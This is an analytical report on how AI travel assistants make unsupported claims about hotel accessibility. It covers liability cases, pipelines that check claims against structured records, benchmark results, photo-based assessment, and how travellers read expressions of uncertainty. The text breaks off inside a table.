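A duty of care is harder to establish for a developer such as OpenAI or Google, which usually has no contract with the hotel and may not sell the room. Rivers based Air Canada's duty on its commercial relationship with Moffatt as a service provider to a consumer. Someone who pays for an assistant has such a relationship with its developer, but they are paying for the assistant, not the hotel. Someone who uses a free version has an even weaker argument.

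Negligence would also be hard to define for a product that answers questions about millions of places. A claimant could use published tests to show that the developer should have known about the errors. In the Zurich benchmark, for example, every commercial system with web search contradicted the reference data in at least 9% of answers about named places. The developer might reply that occasional errors are unavoidable and that it warned users about them.

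The most direct European ruling came on 28 May 2026, when a Munich regional court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a summary had falsely said that a publishing house ran subscription scams. The Decoder (2026) reports that the court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results, which list other people's pages. The court also refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's material, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*.

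This reasoning would also cover a false statement about a hotel entrance. But the claimant in Munich was the business that the statement described, not a reader who relied on it. The closest equivalent is a hotel that an assistant wrongly describes as inaccessible. The hotel may be a more realistic claimant than a traveller, who would find the error hard to sue over or even discover. If the assistant wrongly describes a hotel as accessible, the ruling helps a misled traveller establish whose statement it was, but the traveller would still have to prove reliance and loss.

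The ruling is preliminary, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. It doesn't bind other courts.

An American case may test whether a developer owes a duty to a user who relies on an assistant's false answer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit filed in California by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Medical advice differs from hotel information in many ways, but the same question arises when a user relies on a false accessibility claim.

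### Who pays when several companies are involved

A single wrong answer can involve a hotel's record, a platform's software and a developer's model. Morgan Lewis describes how each company can blame another. The hotel points to old information on the platform, the platform points to its AI supplier, and the supplier points to how the platform set up the model.

The companies can settle by contract which of them is responsible. Morgan Lewis recommends that they agree in advance who is responsible for inaccurate information, who handles customers' claims and who pays refunds. It also advises them to decide whether compensation includes the extra cost of a replacement, since a last-minute room may cost three times as much as the original. For a wheelchair user, the difference in price could be larger because fewer rooms would be suitable.

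Such contracts determine which company finally bears the cost, but not normally whom the guest may sue. In most cases the practical choice is to sue the company that took the booking, since the guest may not know that the AI supplier exists. That company can then try to recover the money from the others. A traveller who got the false answer from a general assistant and then booked directly with the hotel doesn't have this option, because the false claim came from the assistant's developer and not from the hotel that took the booking.

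### Does "AI can make mistakes" protect the company?

Most assistants warn that their answers may be wrong. The legal argument for these warnings is that they affect what a user can reasonably rely on, which is one of the five elements in *Moffatt*. Someone who reads "check important information" and then books a non-refundable room without phoning may seem partly responsible for the result. Morgan Lewis accepts that warnings can help set reasonable expectations, and that terms limiting a company's liability may reduce what it has to pay.

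The argument against general warnings is that they give the user almost no information. The same warning appears beside correct and incorrect answers, so a guest can't tell from it that the lift is in the record while the level entrance is a guess. It also leaves the customer to check the answer, which they may be unable to do. Morgan Lewis adds that a warning is less convincing when the company advertises a hands-free service but its terms require the traveller to confirm every detail.

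The Munich court similarly rejected Google's argument that users can check the linked sources and know not to trust AI blindly. It said that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever published it, and compared the summary to a misleading newspaper teaser, which can be unlawful even if nobody reads the full article. The Next Web adds that barely 1% of users click on a source in an AI Overview.

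Neither decision settles whether a warning about AI errors would defeat a misled traveller's claim. Rivers considered only a link to the correct page, not a warning of that kind. The publisher in Munich hadn't relied on the summary, so a warning to readers had little bearing on the damage to its reputation. A traveller who saw the warning and booked anyway would have a harder case to make. The law does bar some disclaimers outright. In the UK, for instance, a business can't use its consumer terms to exclude liability for injury caused by its negligence, so a disclaimer wouldn't defeat a claim from a guest hurt in a fall that was the hotel's fault.

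A warning is probably most useful to the developer of a free assistant that suggests several hotels and links to their websites. It should help a hotel much less if the hotel's own chatbot wrongly tells a guest that there are no steps at the door, because the hotel could have checked.

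## How can a system tie each claim to verified data?

A hotel or booking platform can use a program to check every statement about accessibility against its records before a guest reads it. A stricter design has ordinary software insert the accessibility facts, so the language model writes only the text around them. Both methods can make the text match the records, but neither verifies that the records are correct.

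### A record that a program can check

The Alder's record has so far held one value for each feature. A program also needs a record of what each entry means, who supplied it and when. Suppose the owner fills in a new form in March 2026 but skips the questions about the entrance and the shower.

| Field | Meaning | State | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | A cabin lift, not a stairlift | present | owner's form | 3 March 2026 |
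| Accessible rooms | At least one room with grab rails | present | owner's form | 3 March 2026 |
| Step-free entrance | No steps between street and reception | unknown | – | – |
| Roll-in shower | No raised edge | unknown | – | – |
| Hearing loop | A working loop at reception | absent | owner's form | 3 March 2026 |

The stated meaning stops a stairlift from counting as a lift, and skipped questions stay unknown instead of becoming "no". The date lets the program treat an old entry as unknown until someone checks it again. The time limit depends on the feature, since a door width may stay the same for decades while a lift can break down at any time. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how long a fact is likely to stay true, but a short list of expiry periods would probably be enough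 for access data.

These data are still self-declared. A cautious platform might count a feature as confirmed only if a surveyor has recorded it on site, but the owner's word is enough for this example.

### From a need to a checked sentence

A guest writes that she uses a wheelchair and washes in a shower chair, and she asks whether the Alder would suit her. The system could handle her question as follows.

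```
fields = fields_for(need)        # entrance, lift, roll-in shower

for hotel in hotels:
    if any field is ABSENT:      rule the hotel out
    else if all are PRESENT:     list it as a match
    else:                        list it as unconfirmed

draft = model writes about the hotel from its known entries

for claim in access_claims(draft):
    entry = matching_field(claim)
    if entry is missing or UNKNOWN:
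        if the guest needs the feature:  mark it unconfirmed
        else:                            delete the claim
    else if entry contradicts claim:     replace it with the entry
    else:                                keep it, attach source and date
```

The function `fields_for` looks the need up in a table written by someone who understands access. A real table would include door widths and turning space as well. The first loop then puts the Alder among the unconfirmed hotels, because its lift is present but its entrance and shower are unknown. If she had asked for any suitable hotel nearby, the Alder would not appear among the matches. She asked about it by name, so the model writes a draft:

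"The Alder is a charming hotel near the station, with a lift, a lowered reception desk and step-free access throughout. Its accessible rooms have roll-in showers, and reception has a hearing loop."

The second loop takes the draft apart.

| Claim | Entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has a lift | present | keep, attach source |
| The reception desk is lowered | no such field | delete |
| There is step-free access throughout | unknown | mark unconfirmed |
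| The hotel has accessible rooms | present | keep, attach source |
| Those rooms have roll-in showers | unknown | mark unconfirmed |
| Reception has a hearing loop | absent | replace |

The remaining text is "The Alder is a charming hotel near the station, with a lift and accessible rooms. It has no hearing loop", followed by the source, "owner's form, 3 March 2026", and a note that the entrance and shower are unconfirmed. If the program had only deleted the claim about the shower, the guest would have had no answer to her question about it.

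The draft's phrase "step-free access throughout" covers far more than the entrance, so confirming that the entrance is step-free would not be enough to support it. The matching step therefore has to compare how much the claim and the data cover, as well as their subjects. The program didn't check "near the station" because it didn't treat the phrase as a claim about access, although it is one for a guest who can walk only 100 metres.

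### What a checker lets through

A checker that works on free text misses some unsupported claims and rejects some supported ones. Suppose a platform's drafts contain 1,000 claims about access, of which 50 are unsupported. If the checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims, it removes 45 and five still reach guests. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 950, it removes about 48 supported claims, so more than half of its deletions are mistakes. Each mistaken deletion may hide a lift or a level entrance from someone who needs it.

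The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever unsupported claims are fairly rare. A developer who measures only how many false claims the checker stops will miss the true ones it wrongly rejects. A checker that rejects anything doubtful will let fewer false claims through but reject more true ones.

### Five methods and what they guarantee

The pipeline combines several methods that developers also use separately.

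| Method | What it guarantees | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | nothing, though they may reduce errors | the model ignores or misapplies them |
| Retrieval | the model received some documents or records | they are outdated, concern another place or don't mention the feature |
| Citation | the reader can look up a source | the source is real but doesn't support the sentence |
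| Automatic claim checking | a program compared every claim it found with the data | it misses a claim or accepts a loose match |
| Fixed templates | every fact in the template comes from the record | the record is wrong, or the surrounding text hints at more |

Di Meglio and colleagues relied on instructions when they developed CaleidoHotels, and they published the ones for Mixtral, the larger of their two models. If a category was empty or contained "no info", Mixtral was to refer the customer to the hotel, for example with "For information on dining options, please ask at reception." It was also to leave out anything it wasn't sure about. Even so, 1.2% of the features it stated were hallucinated, and the comparison with the smaller model can't show how much the instruction helped.

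The instruction applies to whole categories, but access features tend to be missing one at a time. A "rooms" category that lists flat-screen TVs and private bathrooms isn't empty, so a model following the rule has no reason to refer the guest to reception about missing shower details. The same prompt also discourages caution by requiring Mixtral to write at least 200 words under eight headings, make the description interesting and try to sell the hotel. With a sparse record, it would probably be hard to reach 200 words without inventing something.

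Combining retrieval with strict instructions doesn't prevent unsupported claims either. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents that plan trips by searching a database of fictional hotels, attractions, flights and cars. The instructions told them to use only what the search tools returned and never to invent anything. The best agent, GPT-5.6, still produced plans with at least one item that didn't match the database in 5.1% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-Next-80B, did so in 40%. Some of these mismatches may be wrong flight times rather than inventions. But one agent, Nova-Pro, booked hotels from the database for a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki and then scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, which are real but not in the database. It drew on memory despite having search results, and an unverified level entrance could get into a description of the Alder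 the same way.

Retrieval from the open web brings in errors from the web. In the Zurich tests, it increased both correct and contradictory answers. Zhao and colleagues list outdated, irrelevant and unverifiable references among the new problems that retrieval creates, and describe many remedies. Some of these remedies are poorly suited to accessibility information. For example, one system for writing news reports limits its sources to roughly the past two weeks. A hotel assistant with that rule would discard a careful accessibility survey from last year but keep a sponsored article about "fully accessible" hotels published this morning.

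A citation is useful only if the source supports the exact sentence. Suppose an assistant writes that the Alder has roll-in showers and links to the hotel's page about its rooms. The page mentions accessible rooms, which may well reassure a guest who glances at it, but it contains nothing about showers. Zhao and colleagues describe a system that grades retrieved passages by whether they support an answer fully, partially or not at all. For accessibility claims, partial support should probably count as no support, because the unsupported part is often the part that matters.

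Citations may still discourage made-up claims, as the evidence rule may have done in the audit of five archaeological parks. But even a citation that supports its sentence can mislead if the source is the park's own claim to be "fully accessible". Printing the source and date in the answer seems more useful than only giving a link, because few people open links and a label such as "owner's form, 2019" shows that the information is self-reported and may be out of date.

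Some automatic checks suit accessibility claims better than others. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that test whether each statement follows from the retrieved text and search for more evidence if it doesn't. SelfCheckGPT checks several answers from the same model for disagreement. This may work well for invented dates, which tend to change from one answer to the next. It seems much less suitable for the Alder's entrance, because a model that has learned that modern hotels usually have level entrances could give the same unsupported answer each time.

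A checker that compares the draft with evidence avoids that problem but may too readily accept details that aren't in the evidence, as GPT-4 did at Expedia. It has to reject an accessibility claim if the relevant field is blank, however plausible the claim is. Structured records make this easier because the program only has to look up one field instead of judging whether a paragraph implies the claim.

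Fixed templates give the strongest guarantee. The software prints "Lift: yes (owner's form, 3 March 2026)" directly from the record without passing the value through the model, which prevents copying errors such as an altered door width.

Travellers ask questions that templates don't cover. A guest may want to know whether there is somewhere to sit while waiting for the lift, and no form has a box for that. A model can search reviews and photographs for an answer. Templates also don't control the text around them. If the model writes "roll straight in from the street and relax" above a list that marks entrance access as unknown, many readers will believe the sentence.

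For a hotel listing, the best approach is probably to use a template for the facts, instruct the model not to mention access at all, and run a checker on the text it writes. The checker can then flag any access claim in that text as an error, even if it is true. Conversation needs more freedom, so the full pipeline seems worth the extra effort there. No published test appears to have compared these five methods on the same set of accessibility claims, so this ranking is based mainly on how the methods work.

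### When the data are complete and the agent still misses the need

A system can make only accurate claims about access and still recommend the wrong hotel if it doesn't translate the traveller's need into the right data fields. TREK tests this step. Each trip can include up to three of 13 traveller types, such as "with pets" or "disabled traveler", and each type has a fixed list of required facilities. A program checks whether the hotels, attractions and cars in the agent's plan have them.

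| Booking | Facilities listed for "disabled traveler" |
|---|---|
| Hotel | accessible entrances; ramps or lifts; adapted rooms or bathrooms; Braille signage |
| Attraction | ramps; elevators; wheelchair rentals; accessible restrooms |
| Car | wheelchair space; hand controls; accessible vehicles |

GPT-5.6 chose facilities that met the travellers' needs on only 46.3% of the tasks where this test applied, though it passed each of TREK's other tests on at least 86.7% of tasks. The other 14 agents all did worse at choosing suitable facilities. Missing data can't explain this, because the database listed every hotel's amenities in full and the agents could search by amenity. Every feasible trip also had a solution within budget, and the instructions stated that the type of traveller was a requirement and that the booking itself must meet any accessibility need.

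The 46.3% is a success rate for whole trips across all 13 types of traveller, so it doesn't measure success for disabled people specifically. A trip to two cities with two types of traveller involves eight checks for hotels and attractions alone. An agent that passed each check 91% of the time, independently, would pass all eight on only 47% of trips. GPT-5.6 may therefore have made the right choice in most individual cases, but one unsuitable hotel is enough to ruin a trip.

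In other ways the test is too easy. A hotel passes for a disabled traveller if it has *any one* of the listed facilities. In symbols, if *A* is the set of amenities the hotel has and *F* the list for that traveller, TREK requires only that

*A* ∩ *F* ≠ ∅,

which means that the two sets share at least one item. A hotel with Braille signs and a flight of steps at the door would pass for a wheelchair user. The access chain requires

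*F* ⊆ *A*,

which means that the hotel has everything on the list, where *F* now contains what this particular guest needs. The difference is large. If each of four facilities were present in half of all hotels, independently, 94% of hotels would have at least one of them and only 6% would have all four. TREK is similarly lenient about attractions, because only the best one the agent chose in each city has to qualify.

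Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the lists themselves and that no survey supports them. If an agent chose a hotel for a good reason that isn't on the list, the program would still mark the choice as a failure. But the solution for access seems clear enough. If a guest's needs correspond to known fields, software can apply the filter every time instead of relying on the model to do it.

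TREK measures unmet needs, but it doesn't check what an agent writes about a hotel's amenities. Its hallucination test compares names and identifiers, such as the hotel's name and city, so it wouldn't penalize an agent that booked a real hotel and invented a roll-in shower for it. TREK also doesn't show whether agents admit that no accessible hotel is available. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of TREK's impossible tasks, but those tasks were impossible because a flight, named place or type of car didn't exist, or because the budget was too small.

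### What a photograph can support

A photograph can fill some gaps in a record. If the Alder's owner skipped the question about the entrance but uploaded a picture of it, a model could check the picture for steps. Two studies give some idea of how reliable the result would be.

Huang and colleagues built Accessibility Scout on GPT-4o. A user describes their abilities and a planned activity, such as a date at a restaurant. The system splits the activity into tasks like eating or using the toilet, and splits those into movements such as reaching. It then marks anything in a photograph of the place that could get in the way. If the user corrects it, the system updates its description of them.

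The researchers ran it on 500 photographs of places in nine US cities. Human raters checked 3,590 of the barriers reported by the version with no information about the user, and found that 237, or 6.6%, were hallucinated. Many of these involved objects that weren't in the picture, such as checkout counters and TV remotes. The raters checked only whether the object was there and correctly identified. They didn't judge whether a counter was too high, since that depends on the person.

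This error rate covers only invented barriers, which make a place look less accessible than it is. The study did not measure how often the system missed real barriers, so that rate could be high even though this one is low. Missed barriers are more dangerous for someone who takes a result listing no barriers as proof of access.

Ten people with a range of mobility, nine of them with a diagnosed disability, then spent about an hour correcting the system. Afterwards, they rated warnings for usefulness from 1 to 7, without knowing which version had produced each one. Warnings that only the personalised version gave averaged 4.68, compared with 3.35 for those that only the general version gave. When both versions reported the same barrier, personalised wording made no significant difference. The benefit came from choosing the right things to look for, the step that was hardest for TREK's agents.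 Two participants still saw warnings about tasks they couldn't do anyway, such as using a seat when they can't transfer out of their wheelchair.

Checking a photograph cost about two US cents in 2025, so a platform could check 20 pictures of a hotel for roughly 40 cents. But a model can't determine everything from a photograph. Huang and colleagues point out that the system can't take exact measurements, that a path may be clear in summer and covered in snow in winter, and that professional photographs may flatter a place. A photograph also won't show a step just outside the frame. For the Alder, such a photograph could justify at most something like "no step visible in the owner's photo from June 2025". That is a weaker claim than "step-free entrance: present", and the record should distinguish the two.

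In *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026) compared accessibility scores based on photographs with a wheelchair's movement through the same places. They attached a smartphone to a manual wheelchair, pushed it along busy routes at the University of Florida and recorded where it slowed down or stopped. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, then scored Google Street View pictures of 407 locations for accessibility. If the scores were accurate, the wheelchair should have spent longer at places with low scores, giving a correlation close to −1 between score and time spent.

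| Model | General prompt | With access standards and expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.40 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

Access standards and expert advice helped all three models, but asking specific questions mattered more. The correlation between InternVL's scores and stopping time was only −0.21 when it answered a single overall question about accessibility, but −0.54 when it answered ten separate ones. This supports asking about the entrance, the ramp and the surface separately, as the pipeline does. Even at −0.54, though, the scores account for only about 29% of the variation in stopping time (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

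The scores were much better at finding the worst places. All 20 locations that InternVL ranked lowest were among the 10% of locations where the wheelchair spent the longest. A city could use such a list to decide where to send an inspector first. It would be much riskier to tell a wheelchair user that the remaining 387 locations are fine, and the models struggled with subtle surface damage and temporary obstacles.

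The comparison has weaknesses. The person in the wheelchair was able-bodied, and a researcher pushed it. A long stop could mean a broken pavement or a red traffic light, and nobody independently checked which. The wheelchair also followed only routes it could get through, so places that block a wheelchair completely are probably underrepresented. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for preliminary screening, which seems right. For a hotel record, a system can treat a model's reading of a photograph as a reason to ask the owner about the entrance, and it can show the guest the photograph.

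### What Google Maps and Booking.com do

The large platforms already combine records, reviews and pictures in their answers. In March 2026, Google Maps launched Ask Maps in the United States and India to answer questions about places in conversation. According to Daniel (2026), in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, it draws on information about more than 300 million places and on reviews from over 500 million contributors. Google says in an announcement about its Indian service that its AI model, Gemini, summarises reviews and web content to produce tips about a place.

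A program could check an answer against Google's access attributes, such as whether a place has a wheelchair-accessible entrance. But Daniel doesn't explain whether Ask Maps does this, or what it does when the attribute is blank. The post's examples concern phone charging, tennis courts and vegan food. Ask Maps remembers that a user likes vegan restaurants, and it could remember a need for a step-free entrance in the same way. That would save people from repeating themselves, but only if the system treats the need as a strict filter. A wheelchair user may be unable to enter a restaurant that doesn't meet that need, whereas a vegan can usually find something to order at an ordinary restaurant.

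Ask Maps can also act on its answers. It could help users book restaurant tables from the start, and in August *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced that it could order food too. Checking access claims is more useful before a booking than after it, because the user may never read the details once the table is reserved.

Booking.com has a comparable feature called Property Q&A. Its parent company, Booking Holdings, said in 2024 that the feature answers a traveller's question from the property's listing, guest reviews and photographs. The company was also testing review summaries and planned to tailor them to each traveller's priorities, such as wheelchair accessibility. For access, tailored summaries would be an improvement on summaries of common themes, which can obscure a few wheelchair users' complaints about a step.

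A system that uses three sources is more likely to find one that mentions the feature, but the sources can disagree. The Alder's listing might include "accessible rooms", a review might complain about the bathtub, and a photograph might show a level shower in a different room. A system that blends all three into one answer hides the conflict. If it showed each source with its date, the guest could see that the complaint is from last month and the listing from 2020.

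Neither company's announcements give an error rate for these features' answers about accessibility. OpenAI, which supplies models to Booking.com, says "more accurate in-app answers" from Property Q&A have reduced the number of customers who contact support. Fewer contacts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a guest who believes a wrong answer about the shower has no reason to contact anyone until she arrives.

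## What should an assistant say when the data are silent?

The Alder's record has no value for the entrance or the shower. An assistant that describes both as suitable risks a false yes, but one that hides every place with a blank field can leave a disabled traveller with very few options. If an assistant for Zurich hid every place for which Armitage and colleagues had no evidence about the relevant kind of disability, it would remove 17% of places for people with mobility needs, 94% for people with cognitive needs and 96% for people with hearing needs. The real losses would be larger, because a museum with data on any hearing feature counts as covered, even if there is no data on the hearing loop a visitor needs.

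### When is the trip worth the risk?

Suppose a successful trip is worth *B* to a traveller, a failed one costs *L*, and staying at home counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the feature is present, the average value of going is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

For a guest who prefers a lift but can manage the stairs, *L* might equal *B*, which makes the threshold 50%. A wheelchair user who can't use stairs might lose the fare, the night's sleep and the wedding they came for. If that makes *L* nine times as large as *B*, the threshold is 90%. With an estimated 70% chance of a working lift, an assistant should encourage the first guest to book and advise the wheelchair user to find out more.

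The arithmetic is the same as in the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with *L* in place of the penalty for a wrong answer. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because harms differ between applications and groups of users. This is less of a problem for an assistant talking to one person than for a shared test, because the assistant can ask how a wrong answer would affect that person. "If there turned out to be steps, could you still stay there?" would usually be enough, without a diagnosis. Many of the people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* told assistants what they needed without naming their condition, and one was uncomfortable with profiling questions.

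Travellers can also phone before they go. If the call takes time and effort worth *c* and always gives the correct answer, phoning first has a value of *pB* − *c*. It is the best choice when *p* lies between *c*/*B* and 1 − *c*/*L*. With *B* = 1, the ranges are as follows.

| Cost of a failed trip | Easy call (*c* = 0.1) | Difficult call (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 1 | 10% to 90% | never |
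| *L* = 9 | 10% to 99% | 50% to 94% |

A wheelchair user who finds phoning easy should call nearly every hotel that might be suitable, so suggesting a good question to ask may help them more than giving a better estimate of the odds. For a deaf traveller who finds phoning difficult, a hotel with a 40% chance of being suitable isn't worth the effort of calling. If the assistant makes asking easier, that hotel becomes worth considering.

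### Five links at 95%

The threshold applies to the whole access chain. If five independent features each have a 95% chance of being present, the chance that all five are present is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That is enough for the guest with a 50% threshold but not for the one who needs 90%. To reach 90% overall, each feature would need a probability of about 98%.

The chance that a hotel has all five features depends on whether they tend to be missing together. If they do, it could be as high as 95%. If no hotel lacks more than one, it falls to 75%. An assistant that reports "95% likely" five times leaves the traveller to work this out, and many people would probably read the list as good news.

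A blank field usually matters more than small doubts about the others. Suppose a visit depends on five features, with a 95% chance that each of four is suitable and a 60% chance that the entrance is. The chance that all five are suitable is then about 49%. Making one of the four certain would raise it to only 51%, while a call that brought the entrance up to 95% would raise it to 77%. The assistant should therefore name the least certain feature and help the traveller ask about it.

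### Five possible answers

An assistant asked about the Alder's entrance could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | Wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the hotel | (the Alder doesn't appear) | The traveller can't ask about a hotel they never see |
| List it as unknown | "There is no information about steps at the entrance." | It gives the traveller no next step |
| Give a probability | "There is a 60% chance that the entrance is level." | The number may describe similar hotels and not the Alder |
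| Quote the source and date | "The owner's form of 3 March 2026 lists a lift but leaves the entrance blank." | A named source can make the hotel seem more reliable than it is |
| Supply a question | "Ask the hotel: how many steps are there between the street and reception?" | Somebody still has to ask |

Omitting a hotel is reasonable if the traveller wants any suitable room and there are plenty of confirmed matches. It makes little sense if they asked about the Alder by name, or if they need a hearing loop and no hotel is confirmed to have one. An assistant can also combine the other four responses.

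### Can a model's probability be trusted?

A probability looks like the ideal answer, because travellers could compare it with their own threshold. But the model has to know how uncertain it is. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this by giving 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asking for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

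(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

A quarter of the questions concerned facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. These facts are much like a detail left blank in a hotel record. The better models tended to give 25% as their confidence, which was too low, since they were right more often than that. This is encouraging, but the test required a number every time, so it can't show whether a model would express uncertainty unprompted in an ordinary conversation about hotels.

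Even a well-calibrated probability may contain little information about the Alder. Suppose 60% of similar hotels have a level entrance and the model has no other information. The right answer for each hotel is then "60%", which doesn't help anyone tell which ones have a level entrance. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. It also excludes claims whose truth changes over time, which would include whether a lift is working.

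Choosing the options that look best makes overconfidence worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Open mathematics problems are very different from hotel entrances, and the model may have been overconfident about all the geometry problems, including those it didn't pick. But some of the gap probably comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. An assistant that searches 200 hotels for the one most likely to have a level entrance would also tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated.

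A model could apply the traveller's confidence threshold itself instead of reporting a number. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a confidence target, such as 90%, in the prompt and answer only if they could meet it. They traced part of an earlier attempt's failure to a training method that rescaled the rewards for each group of answers, which mostly erased the difference between mild and severe penalties for mistakes. They removed the rescaling and also kept the largest penalties from dominating the training.

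As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target. For the wheelchair user with *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, acting on answers that are right 81% of the time is worth 0.81 − 0.19 × 9 = −0.9 per trip, much worse than staying at home. This was a small model answering questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge, and a stronger one might come closer. For now, it seems better to describe a blank field as unknown than as 60%.

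### How people read expressions of doubt

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Half the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. None of the scores made people significantly more accurate. People who saw scores for each word agreed with the AI more often (73% against 67%), and those who saw scores for each step were much less likely to click on a link to check (32% against 56%).

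The researchers suggest that people who saw the step-by-step scores felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. A hotel answer with separate percentages for the entrance, lift and shower would look similar, so it might discourage wheelchair users from making a phone call they ought to make. This is an inference from medical questions, and people may check more carefully when their own holiday depends on the answer.

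Evidence on verbal hedging is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." did reduce reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Another study described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* may explain why expressing doubt alone often fails to help. Participants followed the AI's confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a traveller doesn't know whether the Alder has a step either, so they need a way to find out.

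Links to sources can help people judge an answer, but many people never open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%, though 189 participants never clicked on a link. When a wrong answer came with an explanation as well as links, agreement rose to 77%, nearly cancelling the benefit. But people at a workshop held for the Zurich project said they preferred detailed explanations supported by evidence.

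The links in that experiment led to real, relevant pages. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested search answers on 4,927 Americans and found that links increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations increased trust, although trust was lower among people who checked them. None of these experiments tested an answer that gives the source and date in the sentence itself, but people who never click would at least see them there.

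Li and Aral also found that colouring text by the AI's confidence reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low. A green mark beside a correct statement about a surveyed lift could therefore make a guest doubt the statement.

General warnings seem to do little. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's survey of 52 people, found that the position and prominence of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence. The sample was small, and the answers can't have measured influence very well, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

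The evidence fits a short answer that states what is unknown, names the source and suggests what to ask: "I can't confirm whether the Alder has a step-free entrance or shower. The owner's form, dated 3 March 2026, lists a lift but leaves the entrance and shower blank. You could ask how many steps there are between the street and reception, and whether the shower has a raised edge."

### Who should do the checking?

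An obvious objection is that this answer gives the work back to the disabled person, who may have turned to an assistant to avoid an hour of research. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes its interviewees' strategies for managing their assistants, which included checking, as "effective and expensive" and available mainly to the people best equipped to build them. Verifying is also hardest for people who can't easily phone a hotel or see a photograph.

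Saying which features are unknown reduces the guest's work. Suppose a guest needs five features. If the assistant only says "please verify", the guest has to check all five at every hotel. If it confirms three with dates, says there is no data on the other two, and drafts a message asking about them, the guest only has to send that message. They can also skip any hotel confirmed to lack a feature they need.

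This reply is convincing for a wheelchair user in Zurich, where most places have some mobility data. It is much weaker for someone who needs a hearing loop, because that field is blank for nearly every venue. The assistant makes each enquiry easier, but they would still have to send the same question to nearly all of them.

It would be fairer for the platform to ask. If 40 guests a year want to know about the Alder's entrance, they make 40 calls, whereas a platform could call once and store the answer. The Zurich test questions cover 59 accessibility features, and asking about each one in advance at all 4,514 places would take more than 266,000 questions. A platform could instead ask when the first guest needs to know, and keep the answer for later guests.

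Some travellers will still want to check for themselves, and the platform should give them the evidence in a form they can use, as *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* recommends. A deaf guest could be given a written transcript of a phone call. A blind guest would need a description of any photograph the hotel sent, ideally written by someone who had seen the entrance.

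### Agents that ask the venue

An AI agent could make these enquiries by phone or message, but no published test appears to show how accurate the access information it got would be. Phoning first did not prevent problems for several of the travellers whom hotels and restaurants let down.

The wording of the question probably matters a lot. A receptionist may say yes to "Are you accessible?" out of politeness, but has to picture the entrance to answer "How many steps are there between the street and reception?" As an invented example, suppose the entrance has a 60% chance of being level. Staff at hotels with a level entrance confirm it 98% of the time, and staff at other hotels wrongly say the same 20% of the time. Hearing that the entrance is level then raises the probability to 0.588/(0.588 + 0.080), or 88%. If a more precise question halves the false assurances, the probability rises to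 94%, which is above the wheelchair user's threshold, so in this example one call is enough only if the caller asks the more precise question.

The agent also has to keep enough detail for the next guest to judge the answer. Armitage and colleagues keep conflicting information along with the value they chose so they can trace errors later. A similar record of a call to the Alder might look like this.

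| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
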